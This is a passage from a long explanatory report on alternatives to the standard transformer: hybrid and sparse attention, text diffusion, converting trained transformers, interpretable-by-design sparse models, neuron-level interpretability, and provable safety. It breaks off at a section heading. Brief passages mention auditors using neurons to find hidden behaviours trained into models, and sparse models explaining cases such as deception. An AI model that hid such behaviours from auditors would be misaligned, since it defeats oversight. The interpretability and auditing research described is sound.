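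These reasons support both sides of the argument about lock-in, because poor reasoning is a defect in the design, while immature software is a disadvantage that more work can remove. Sun thought the software problems were solvable and said MiniMax was still working on efficient attention. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, a researcher who blogs as tscholak (2025) objected to the popular reading that MiniMax had declared efficient attention dead.

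Later releases suggest that the choice of linear layer mattered. The Ling family used Lightning Attention in seven out of eight layers until Ling 2.6, in April 2026. Its next versions switched to Kimi Delta Attention instead of returning to full attention. MiniMax turned to sparse attention, which keeps all the keys and values but reads only those that seem most relevant. Raschka lists MiniMax M3, from June 2026, with full attention in only three of its 60 layers and sparse attention in the rest, and M3.1-Flash, from October, with sparse attention in every layer.

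Kimi K3.1 Pro combines both approaches. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it keeps K3's 69 recurrent layers and changes the other 24 so that each token draws on at most 2,048 earlier ones, which means no layer attends to the whole text. Sparse attention doesn't save memory, though. K3.1 Pro stores 33 KiB per token, 6 KiB more than K3, because each of the 24 changed layers also stores a small extra key used to select which tokens to read.

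### Writing many tokens at once

Replacing attention reduces the computation per token, but a model that writes one token at a time still needs 2,000 sequential steps to write a 2,000-token answer. Text diffusion models are designed to need fewer steps. In the most common method, the training program hides a random share of the tokens in a text and the network learns to fill them in. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden and predicts them all. It keeps some of the predictions, often those with the highest probability, hides the rest again and repeats. DiffusionGemma works similarly but starts from random tokens.

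Raschka gives the example of a diffusion model that generates a 2,000-token answer in 64 refinement steps. That is 31 times fewer steps than generating one token at a time, but each step processes all 2,000 positions, for a total of 128,000. A conventional model that stores its keys and values processes each position once. Diffusion can still be faster because a GPU serving one user spends most of its time fetching weights and has unused computing capacity. A busy server uses that capacity by handling many users together, so diffusion may give each user a quicker answer without lowering the company's costs.

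Dubach reports that Google's Gemini Diffusion generated 1,479 tokens per second. In 2025, the start-up Inception Labs reported 1,109 tokens per second on H100 GPUs for the smaller of its Mercury coding models. LLaDA, an academic diffusion model with 8 billion weights, roughly matched Meta's Llama 3 8B. LLaDA also beat the much larger GPT-4o at recalling a fact or a text in reverse order, probably because it had learned to fill in gaps from both sides.

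These results show that a capable language model can be trained without next-token prediction, but not that diffusion can match the best models, since both Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o date from 2024. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list that runs to November 2026, includes DiffusionGemma but no separate text-diffusion version of Gemini.

Post-training is another obstacle for diffusion models. The kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used requires the probability that the model assigns to each answer. For a conventional model, this is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A diffusion model could have filled in the same answer in a huge number of orders, so its developers have to estimate the probability.

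Like DiffusionGemma, most diffusion language models are still transformers. LLaDA, for example, uses Llama 3's architecture without the mask that stops each position from attending to later tokens.

### More radical designs

Pathway's Dragon Hatchling, or BDH, replaces the transformer with a network of artificial neurons whose connections strengthen as it reads. Pathway's 2025 paper reported that BDH matched GPT-2-style transformers of up to a billion weights, a respectable result for a new design but far below the frontier. Its successor, BDH-CQ, followed in August 2026. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, its developers say it costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model on ARC-AGI, a 2019 set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. A system that does this cheaply might be very useful, but the puzzles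 don't test whether it can write software or answer questions about a long document, so it is too early to speak of a "post-transformer" era.

The start-up Subquadratic aims to build models whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length. If its SubQ model does this, the limit that Alman and Yu proved applies to it, whatever its design. Processing very long texts with little computation would not be enough to show that SubQ can replace attention. It would also have to pass a more informative test, of the kind that MiniMax's hybrid failed, by connecting several distant facts as well as a transformer with similar data and training does.

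Yann LeCun's alternative to predicting the next word is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network turns the visible part of a video into a vector, and another predicts the vector for the hidden part. Training minimizes the distance between the predicted and actual vectors, so the model can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. But the distance would also be zero if every input had the same vector, so training needs extra measures to prevent this. JEPA is promising for robots and video, where a description in words leaves out much of the scene. Meta's version, V-JEPA 2, uses transformers for both networks. No JEPA model has yet competed with the leading language models on general text tasks.

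### How many leading models are still transformers?

Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covers 138 models with public weights, going back to GPT-2 and including several versions of some models. Of these, 32 (23%) have linear-attention or other recurrent layers, and only one, xLSTM 7B, has no attention at all.

The newest entries in his gallery give a better picture of late 2026. It lists 29 models dated from 10 September to 23 November:

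| Design | All 29 models | The 14 with at least 500 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 2 | 0 |
| Attention that is sparse, compressed or limited to recent tokens in some or all layers | 21 | 11 |
| Mostly linear-attention or state-space layers, with some attention | 6 | 3 |
| No attention | 0 | 0 |

Whether these models still count as standard transformers depends on the definition. All of them use some attention, but nearly all differ from the 2017 design, which used full attention in every layer. About a fifth replace most of their attention with recurrence, although two of the three large models in that group are versions of Kimi K3.

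The count covers only models with public weights. Google describes Gemini 3 Pro as a sparse transformer, but a sparse transformer may or may not use full attention in every layer. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the architectures of their leading models. They have the same reasons as Moonshot to lower the cost of processing long texts, and some of their models may already be hybrids, so the share of the strongest models that depart from the standard transformer is unknown.

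## Converting a trained transformer into another architecture

Developers usually train hybrid models from scratch, so changing the architecture requires a new pre-training run. If a company could convert its existing transformer instead, it would keep most of what the model had learned and pay only to replace some of the layers.

The main technique for this is distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to reproduce what an existing model (the teacher) computes. In ordinary pre-training, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In distillation, the student has to match the teacher's probability for every token v in the vocabulary:

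L = −Σ p_teacher(v) · ln p_student(v)

Suppose the next word in a text is "sofa", and the teacher gives a probability of 50% to "sofa", 30% to "couch" and 20% to "chair". The student learns from this one example that all three words could fit. Companies mostly use distillation to make smaller models of the same kind. When researchers convert between architectures, the student is about as large as the teacher and starts with copies of many of the teacher's weights.

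### MOHAWK, step by step

In *Transformers to SSMs*, Bick, Li and colleagues (2024) converted Microsoft's Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, into a network that uses Mamba-2 layers instead of attention. Their method, MOHAWK, relies on both kinds of layer combining tokens using a table of weights, called a mixing matrix. Each row shows how much one position draws from itself and each earlier position.

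1. **Match the mixing matrices.** In each layer, training brings the student's matrix as close as possible to the teacher's. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If a row is 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 in the teacher and 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 in the student, the distance for that row is about 0.21. This stage used 80 million tokens.
2. **Match the hidden states.** Training now compares the vectors that come out of each complete layer. This took 160 million tokens.
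3. **Match the outputs.** The student receives copies of the teacher's remaining weights, including the small networks that process each position separately. The whole student then trains on the distillation loss above, for 2.76 billion tokens.

In the first two stages, each student layer gets its input from the teacher's previous layer, so all the layers can train at the same time and errors in one don't affect the next.

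The three stages used 3 billion tokens, 98% fewer than the 150 billion used for Phi-1.5. The reduction in computation is slightly smaller, about 97%, because the teacher has to process the same text, which adds about two operations per weight per token to the usual six for training.

The student averaged 62.6% on six language tests, against 64.9% for Phi-1.5. A Mamba-2 model of similar size, trained from scratch on 315 billion tokens, averaged 59.6%. Phi-1.5 had already beaten that model with less training data, so the student's lead came mostly from Phi-1.5. The student also inherited Phi-1.5's weakness on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Phi-1.5 scored 53.4% and the student 50.1%, while the Mamba-2 model scored 65.7%.

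Researchers disagree about which stages are necessary. In a test with 5 billion tokens, Bick and colleagues got an average of 54.5% from matching outputs alone, 62.3% from matching hidden states as well, and 62.7% with all three stages. Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, also needed the hidden-state stage but gained nothing from matching matrices. *Data Efficient Any Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation via Attention Bridge* (2025) reports that adding hidden-state matching to MOHAWK, with about 2 billion tokens, raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 58 to 74. The best recipe may depend on the models and the budget, in which case conversion also has a tuning gap.

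### How cheap conversion has become

*The Mamba in the Llama*, by Wang and colleagues, appeared in the same month as MOHAWK. Wang and colleagues copied attention's query, key and value weights into the corresponding parts of Mamba layers, then trained the resulting model on 20 billion tokens. *Super Apriel* (2026) credits the paper with showing that academic budgets were enough for conversion. Quality fell as more attention was removed. In figures compiled by Goldstein and colleagues, Llama 3 8B scored 63.9% on MMLU, the version that kept half its attention layers scored 55.7%, and the version with none scored 45.2%.

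LoLCATs, also from 2024, needed only 40 million tokens, but its purely recurrent version scored 23.8% on MMLU, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A converted Llama 3.1 8B that also used attention over nearby tokens scored 54.9%, compared with 66.1% for the original. Goldstein and colleagues suspect that LoLCATs did worse because it used plain linear attention and trained only small adjustments to the weights.

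Their own method, RADLADS, uses 350 to 700 million tokens and removes all the attention. The first two steps of converting a 72-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 took 61.5 hours on eight AMD chips, and the whole conversion cost less than $2,000. At the prices assumed earlier for a fair test, training a model of that size on ten trillion tokens would cost about $7.5 million. The converted model scored 77.5% on MMLU, against 83.4% for the original.

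NVIDIA trained its converted model, Jet-Nemotron, on far more tokens, 400 billion (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Before this training, the researchers searched for the attention layers that mattered most, and found that only two or three were crucial for retrieving information from a text. The smaller version, with 2 billion weights, generates text 47 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B when the context is 64,000 tokens long, and scores slightly higher on a harder version of MMLU (39.0% against 37.8%). Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model it was converted from, scored 28.9%. Some of that gain probably came from the extra training, which included high-quality mathematics and code, rather than from the new layers.

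In *Priming*, Amazon researchers Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) replaced half the attention layers in Qwen3-32B, and the converted model scored 3.8 percentage points higher than the original on reasoning tests. But when they gave the original transformer the same further training, the two models scored within 1% of each other, so the improvement came from the new data, and the conversion itself reduced quality very little. The conversion also made generation up to 2.3 times as fast. Converting the 8-billion-weight version took fewer than 150 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the 36 trillion used to train the original.

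Choosing which layers to keep now also takes little compute. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) does it with 20 million tokens, and *DASH* (2026) describes a search that takes minutes on one GPU.

### The abilities that get lost

The main weakness of converted models is long-range recall, which ordinary test scores don't show. On RULER, with texts of 16,384 tokens, a 7-billion-weight RADLADS model scored 16.5% and its teacher 69.7%. Another RADLADS model gained little from longer reasoning. When Goldstein and colleagues raised the limit on its answers from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, its mathematics score rose from 25.9% to 27.6%, while its teacher's rose from 41.4% to 59.9%. These conversions therefore failed at the tasks for which developers mainly want recurrent layers, handling long texts and long reasoning.

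Much of the recall lost in conversion comes from a few attention heads. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, switched off each head of a small Llama model in turn and measured how much worse the model became at looking up values in a list. A converted model with no attention heads found the right value 13% of the time, compared with 99% for the original. Keeping the ten most important of the 512 heads restored accuracy to 99%.

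In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) also chose which layers to keep by testing recall. They trained on only 2.3 billion tokens and changed how the model represents position. On three tests of finding a single item in 128,000 tokens, their 2-billion-weight model scored 99.8%, 97.8% and 44.8%, while Jet-Nemotron scored zero on all three.

Small errors also build up in a converted model's long answers. In most conversions, the student trains on text that it did not write. When it writes its own answer, an early mistake changes its memory and so affects every later token, and it hasn't been trained to recover from this. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage in which the student writes the text and the teacher gives its probabilities for each token. The answers start at 512 tokens and gradually lengthen to about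 32,000. After 400 million tokens of this training, the student solved 33% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 17–18% for students that trained on existing text or the teacher's answers.

Raje and colleagues also tested earlier conversions, including Llamba and Zebra-Llama, two families of models made from Llama. The table gives each student's average score as a share of its teacher's.

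| Converted model | Training tokens | Retrieval kept | Mathematics kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues, 7 billion weights | up to 0.7 billion | 0.1% | 22% |
| Llamba, 3 billion | 8–12 billion | 0.8% | 47% |
| Zebra-Llama, 8 billion | 11 billion | 68% | 60% |
| Chen and colleagues, 5 billion | 2.3 billion | 58% | 11% |
| Raje and colleagues, from Qwen3-4B | 3 billion | 100% | 83% |
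| Raje and colleagues, from MiMo-7B | 3 billion | 101% | 93% |

The perfect retrieval scores slightly overstate retrieval ability, because the new training included artificial retrieval tasks similar to those in the test, and the texts were no longer than about 32,000 tokens. The mathematics results are more impressive, because MiMo-7B had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and its student kept most of that ability without repeating the process. Developers of a rival architecture could therefore start with a model that already reasons well. There is still a gap on hard problems, however. On the 2024 AIME, the student of Qwen3-4B scored 52.5% and its teacher 73.8%.

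Conversion can also weaken what developers added to a model after pre-training. Chen and colleagues warn that their method may diminish the teacher's instruction-following and alignment behaviour, because they trained on ordinary web text. They think all existing conversions to hybrids have this shortcoming. A developer would have to repeat the safety tests on the converted model, and possibly some of the safety training.

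### What the student inherits

A converted model can keep the internal behavior of the original, even when the new architecture was designed to prevent it. Transformers often develop attention sinks, positions that receive a lot of attention but carry little useful information. A variant called Softpick replaces softmax with a function meant to prevent this. When Goldstein and colleagues converted a Qwen3 model to Softpick, it performed about as well as the original but still had attention sinks. This is a single case, but it suggests that converting a model may not remove its flaws.

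None of these studies turned an opaque model into an equally capable one that people can understand. They replaced attention but kept the small networks between the attention layers, where much of a model's knowledge seems to be stored. Bick and colleagues left those networks unchanged in the final stage with little loss of performance, which more than halved the number of weights they had to train. An interpretable design would also have to replace or explain those networks.

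A network designed to be readable could still learn from a transformer's outputs alone, without copying any weights, but this would probably save much less training. Goldstein and colleagues describe an early attempt to distil into a student with entirely new weights, which needed very long training. The distillation loss also does nothing to make the student readable, since it rewards any computation that produces the right probabilities. If the teacher's ability depends on something that a readable network cannot do efficiently, the student may lose that ability, as recurrent students lost recall.

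### Who gains from cheap conversion?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that the knowledge in today's large models is "locked to their architecture" in practice. Conversion makes it less so. In the example of Arthur's model, lock-in began once A's lead exceeded 20. Suppose 80% of the bonus from each adopter also goes to the other technology, because its users can convert what earlier adopters built. Each step in A's lead then adds only 0.02 to its advantage instead of 0.1, so lock-in begins only once the lead exceeds 100. The market may still lock in, but the technology that is behind has much longer to catch up.

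Conversion also makes it cheaper to try a new design. Gu and colleagues argue that researchers can use it to filter ideas, since a design that fails in conversion is unlikely to succeed in full pre-training. This would replace the first stages of a $58 million series of tests with something a university can afford. But the filter favours designs that resemble attention. Goldstein and colleagues suspect that parts with no counterpart in the teacher help little because the student doesn't train for long enough to learn to use them. Bick and colleagues removed parts of Mamba-2 that improve it when it trains from scratch. A very different design could therefore fail in conversion but still do well when pre-trained from scratch.

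Conversion also benefits the developers of transformers. Someone still has to train the transformer to be converted, and a better transformer makes a better starting point than an older one. If a company keeps its weights private, only that company can copy them into another architecture. Even public weights may come with conditions, and the 72-billion-weight RADLADS model is subject to Qwen's licence. Chen and colleagues write that converted hybrids typically perform worse than those trained from scratch, so a company that can afford pre-training still has a reason to pay for it. No one has published a conversion at the size of the leading models, and Kimi K3 has almost 40 times as many weights as the largest RADLADS model.

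Conversion eases the move to some architectures much more than to others. A recurrent or hybrid network can reuse most of a transformer's weights, while a design built from readable rules or components might reuse almost none. If developers can halve their memory use with a quick conversion, they also have less reason to pursue a design that requires them to start again.

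## What it costs to build a model that is interpretable by design

Anyone with a transformer's weights can read every number in the small networks that conversion leaves in place, but can rarely tell what a particular number is for.

### Many concepts in the same neurons

Ideally, each neuron would stand for one recognisable thing. But in the image model Inception v1, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons that it also uses for other concepts.

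Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three concepts. It can give each concept a direction, 120 degrees apart, so that A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer checks for a concept by taking the dot product with its direction. If only A is present, the result is 1 for A and −0.5 for the other two, and the later layer can ignore anything below zero. If A and B are both present, the result is 0.5 for each. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and every result is 0. The arrangement works well for concepts that rarely occur together. But the first neuron responds to all three, so someone who watches only that neuron will struggle to see a pattern.

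Researchers often try to undo superposition after a model has been trained by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to translate the neurons' activity into a longer list of separate concepts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanations based on these concepts may partly reflect the autoencoder rather than the model, and tries to prevent superposition during training instead.

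### Setting most of the weights to zero

Gao and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, the program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It started with all the weights and tightened the limit gradually, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder to spread a concept widely. (A mixture of experts is different, because almost none of its weights are zero.)

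They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, another program looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task with a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The program froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, so those parts couldn't pass on any information about the text.

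One of the tasks was to close a quotation. In Python, text that opens with a double quotation mark must end with a double one, and text that opens with a single mark must end with a single one. The circuit for this has 12 nodes (neurons and other individual channels) and nine connections, and it works in two steps:

1. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. The first is positive for either kind of opening mark, so it detects a quotation. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
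2. A later attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value. The last token always has the same positive query, so the head attends mainly to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive result makes the model predict a double closing mark, and a negative result a single one.

In an example with invented numbers, the opening quotation mark scores 5 and nine other tokens each score 0, so softmax gives the mark a weight of 0.94. If the mark's value is +1 when it is double and −1 when it is single, the head outputs about +0.94 or −0.94.

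Understanding a circuit can also reveal where it will fail. Another circuit detects whether a list is inside another list by averaging the number of opening brackets over the whole text. Two brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to make mistakes on long lists, and it did, as did dense models (ordinary models, with few zero weights) of similar ability.

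On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary text. Removing only the circuit made the model much worse at the task, which is good evidence that the researchers had found the right part of the network.

### How much of a sparse model can people read?

Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Even these were not fully separate from the rest of the model. The four main components of the quotation circuit had 41 connections in total, and the circuit used nine of them. The bracket circuit had only six channels, but 283 connections linked them to the rest of the network.

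In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested a broader sample of weights. They switched off one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. The rule passed if the first restoration undid at least 75% of the increase in loss caused by switching off the weight, and the second undid no more than 25%.

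| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37% | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 12% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but 85% of the remaining weights in the best model still have no reliable short description. Almost all of the apparent successes for Pythia-70m disappeared on new text, so a plausible explanation can easily be wrong. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that common interpretability methods can produce convincing explanations even for networks with random weights.

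### Why scattered zeros are slow

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. A matrix with one nonzero weight in 1,000 should need a thousandth of the arithmetic, but GPUs can't easily take advantage of that sparsity.

A GPU's matrix units load and multiply whole blocks of numbers, up to 128 × 256 at a time. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are in random positions, a block of that size contains about 33 of them. The chance that a block has none is less than one in 100 trillion, so the GPU can practically never skip one, and nearly all the weights it loads and multiplies by are zeros.

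A program can instead use the chip's general-purpose circuits and fetch only the nonzero weights. But on an H100, these circuits perform about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the matrix units. Going by these speeds alone, skipping zeros should be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers also takes time. NVIDIA's matrix units can also skip zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this at most doubles the speed.

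Training is harder to speed up than running the finished model. Of the six operations per weight per token, two compute the output, two pass the error back through the layers and two calculate how each weight should change. The program can skip the first four for weights that are zero, but it needs the last two for every weight, because some zero weights may need to become nonzero again. Skipping zeros perfectly would therefore make training at most three times as fast, unless researchers find a good approximation for the last two operations.

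### Is the penalty due to the hardware?

Gao and colleagues do not divide their estimate between causes, but their explanation suggests which parts better engineering could remove.

| Cause of the extra computation | Could developers remove it? |
|---|---|
| Multiplying by zeros when the model runs | Largely, with programs or chips that skip them |
| Calculating changes for weights that are zero | Perhaps, by approximating or doing it less often |
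| Neurons that stop working during training, and poor choices of which weights to keep | Probably, with better training methods |
| Fetching and connecting each weight separately | Not completely, on any chip |
| Giving up superposition | Not without making the model harder to read |

Chips designed for sparse networks would still need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right arithmetic circuit, which takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that networks with scattered zeros can never use chip space as efficiently as dense ones. So Hooker's hardware lottery explains only part of the weight-sparse transformer's disadvantage, the part due to today's GPUs.

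Superposition may be useful too. If packing concepts together lets a network do more with the same number of neurons, a network that keeps them apart needs more neurons to do as much. Gao and colleagues found that a few concepts remained spread over several nodes even in their sparse models, and suggested that a small amount of superposition might be fundamentally advantageous.

Gao and colleagues are interested in combining sparse weights with experts, because a GPU can skip an entire expert more easily than scattered zeros. This might make sparse models cheaper to run and easier to separate into parts.

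### What the penalty would mean at the frontier

If the same penalty applied to large models, matching a dense model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. The four largest investors in data centres could afford this, since it is 1% to 14% of what they expect to spend in 2026. But every answer would also require more computation. If prices rose in line with computation, a service that charges $3 per million tokens would charge $300 to $3,000.

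The penalty can also be expressed as a delay. At the estimated sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the time needed to make up for it is

ln(100)/ln(6) ≈ 2.6 years, or ln(1,000)/ln(6) ≈ 3.9 years

With the same budget, a sparse model built in December 2026 would therefore be about as capable as a dense model from between early 2023 and spring 2024. This assumes that sparse models benefit from all the same improvements as dense ones. Even then, the lag would remain because dense models would keep improving, and it would grow if sparse models missed some of the improvements.

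A three-year delay might be acceptable for some uses, such as checking one kind of decision in a hospital. But a company that sells general-purpose models would lose most of its customers to competitors unless a government imposed the same requirement on every company.

These figures are speculative, because nobody has built a large weight-sparse model. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Their results at small sizes are fairly encouraging, since widening a model without adding nonzero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability. But the wider matrices contain more zeros, and GPUs handle sparse matrices badly.

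### Cheaper ways to get a readable model

One way to avoid most of the drawbacks is to keep the dense model and train a sparse one to explain it. Gao and colleagues connected the two with "bridges", which translate one network's activity into the other's at every layer. They trained the sparse model so that a computation could start in either network, switch to the other partway through, and still give nearly the same output.

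Gao and colleagues tested this on a sparse model and a dense model, each with four layers. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then translated that change back into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They don't expect to explain an entire frontier model this way, but they suggest training a sparse model linked to the dense one on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception. A company could then keep selling its dense model.

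In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid using a second model by approximating a weight matrix W from a trained transformer as the product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few places and writes to a few others. The method used less than 1% of the data that competing methods needed to produce equally accurate replacements, and it found circuits with fewer connections. However, they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices only in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and replaced just one matrix in the largest model they tried, which has 27 billion weights.

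Developers can also make only part of a model sparse. The sparse model in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's story experiments combines a sparse core with a dense output layer, which loses less ability than making the whole model sparse.

A milder change is to replace the simple function that each neuron applies. In 2022 Anthropic's softmax linear unit raised the share of neurons that a person could quickly understand from 35% to 60% without reducing performance, though it may have made some other features harder to find. At the opposite extreme, a compiler called Tracr turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. The result is readable by construction, but somebody has to know how to write the program, and developers turned to learning to avoid having to do that.

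Concept-bottleneck language models, such as Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, put the readable part near the output. The network must convert what it has computed into scores for a list of concepts, then predict the next token from those scores. If the word "bank" gets a high score for "money" and a low one for "river", a user can see which meaning the model used, or edit the scores and see how the prediction changes. This needs only ordinary matrix multiplication, so it avoids the problem of scattered zeros. However, the concepts have to be defined, which takes work, and the model may lose accuracy if the list leaves out something useful. The transparency is also more limited, because the layers that calculate the scores can be as hard to understand as those of any other transformer.

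### Are ordinary networks readable already?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability start-up Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can study ordinary networks directly. He helped produce the early evidence for superposition and now thinks that he and others misread it. In his view, the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape that both have.

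He attributes the confusing neurons in the last layers of Inception v1 mainly to faults in its architecture. Engineers later changed the architecture to help deep networks learn, and he finds that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer then become easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Interpretability would then have improved as a side effect of changes made to help learning.

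Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one meaning and spread to nearby ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2–4%. He calls this a working hypothesis and accepts that the numbers depend on what counts as one job.

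His estimate is compatible with the very low score for Pythia-70m's individual weights. A neuron can have a clear function even if none of its many connections has one on its own. Pythia-70m is also hundreds of times smaller than Qwen3-32B, and Cammarata thinks modern models are more readable than researchers believe.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations for each token in a 35-billion-weight mixture of experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used the descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons serve several unrelated functions.

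Two weeks later, Anthropic published similar results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the Bible. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts usually depended on many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact.

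Neurons were also useful for safety work, and using them required neither a new architecture nor a sparse autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models.

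### What a label leaves out

Several researchers think the optimism has gone too far. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

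Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Knowing what most neurons respond to doesn't explain how they work together to produce an answer. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

The number of neurons is a problem even if every neuron is labeled correctly. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At ten words per neuron, explaining one token in the largest model would take almost three million words. An AI system could read all of that, but its users would then have to trust its summary.

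testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one of the original aims of the field was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it. Descriptions that work on familiar text may not help with this. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit did, because it predicted mistakes on long lists that they then found in dense models too.

The companies have a commercial reason to hope Cammarata is right, because they could keep their present models. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire. OpenAI could test the idea on an existing model by using neuron descriptions to predict failures nobody has looked for yet. If the predictions were reliable, few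 developers would have reason to pay 100 times as much for a sparse model.

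## What it costs to build a system whose safety can be proved

Reliable descriptions of neurons would help researchers predict failures, but only the failures they thought to look for. A proof covers every case within stated limits. To prove that their bracket circuit works on short lists, Gao and colleagues would have had to show that it handles every list below some length correctly. Such a proof doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

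### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right. No output takes effect until the verifier approves it.

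Suppose a tiny neural network controls the pump that fills a water tank.

- **World model.** Each minute the water level x rises by the amount the pump adds, u, and falls by the amount customers draw, d. The next level is x + u − d, and d is always between 0.1 and 0.3 metres.
- **Specification.** The level must stay between 2 and 9 metres.
- **Network.** It has one neuron, which sets u = 0.1 · max(0, 8 − x).

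The verifier has to show that every level from 2 to 9 metres leads to another level in that range. Above 8 metres the neuron is off, so the pump adds nothing and the next level is between 7.7 and 8.9. Below 8 metres the next level is 0.9x + 0.8 − d, which is between 2.3 and 7.9. Both results are inside the range, so the level can never leave it however long the pump runs, which no number of test runs could establish.

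But if a pipe bursts and drains 0.7 metres in a minute, a tank at 2 metres falls to 1.9. The proof is correct, but the world model did not include burst pipes.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from a trained black-box simulator to one that provably follows from the laws of physics. Verification ranges from improvised tests to a proof short enough for people to read. For strong guarantees, a verifier must at least be able to calculate how much it has not yet covered.

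### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

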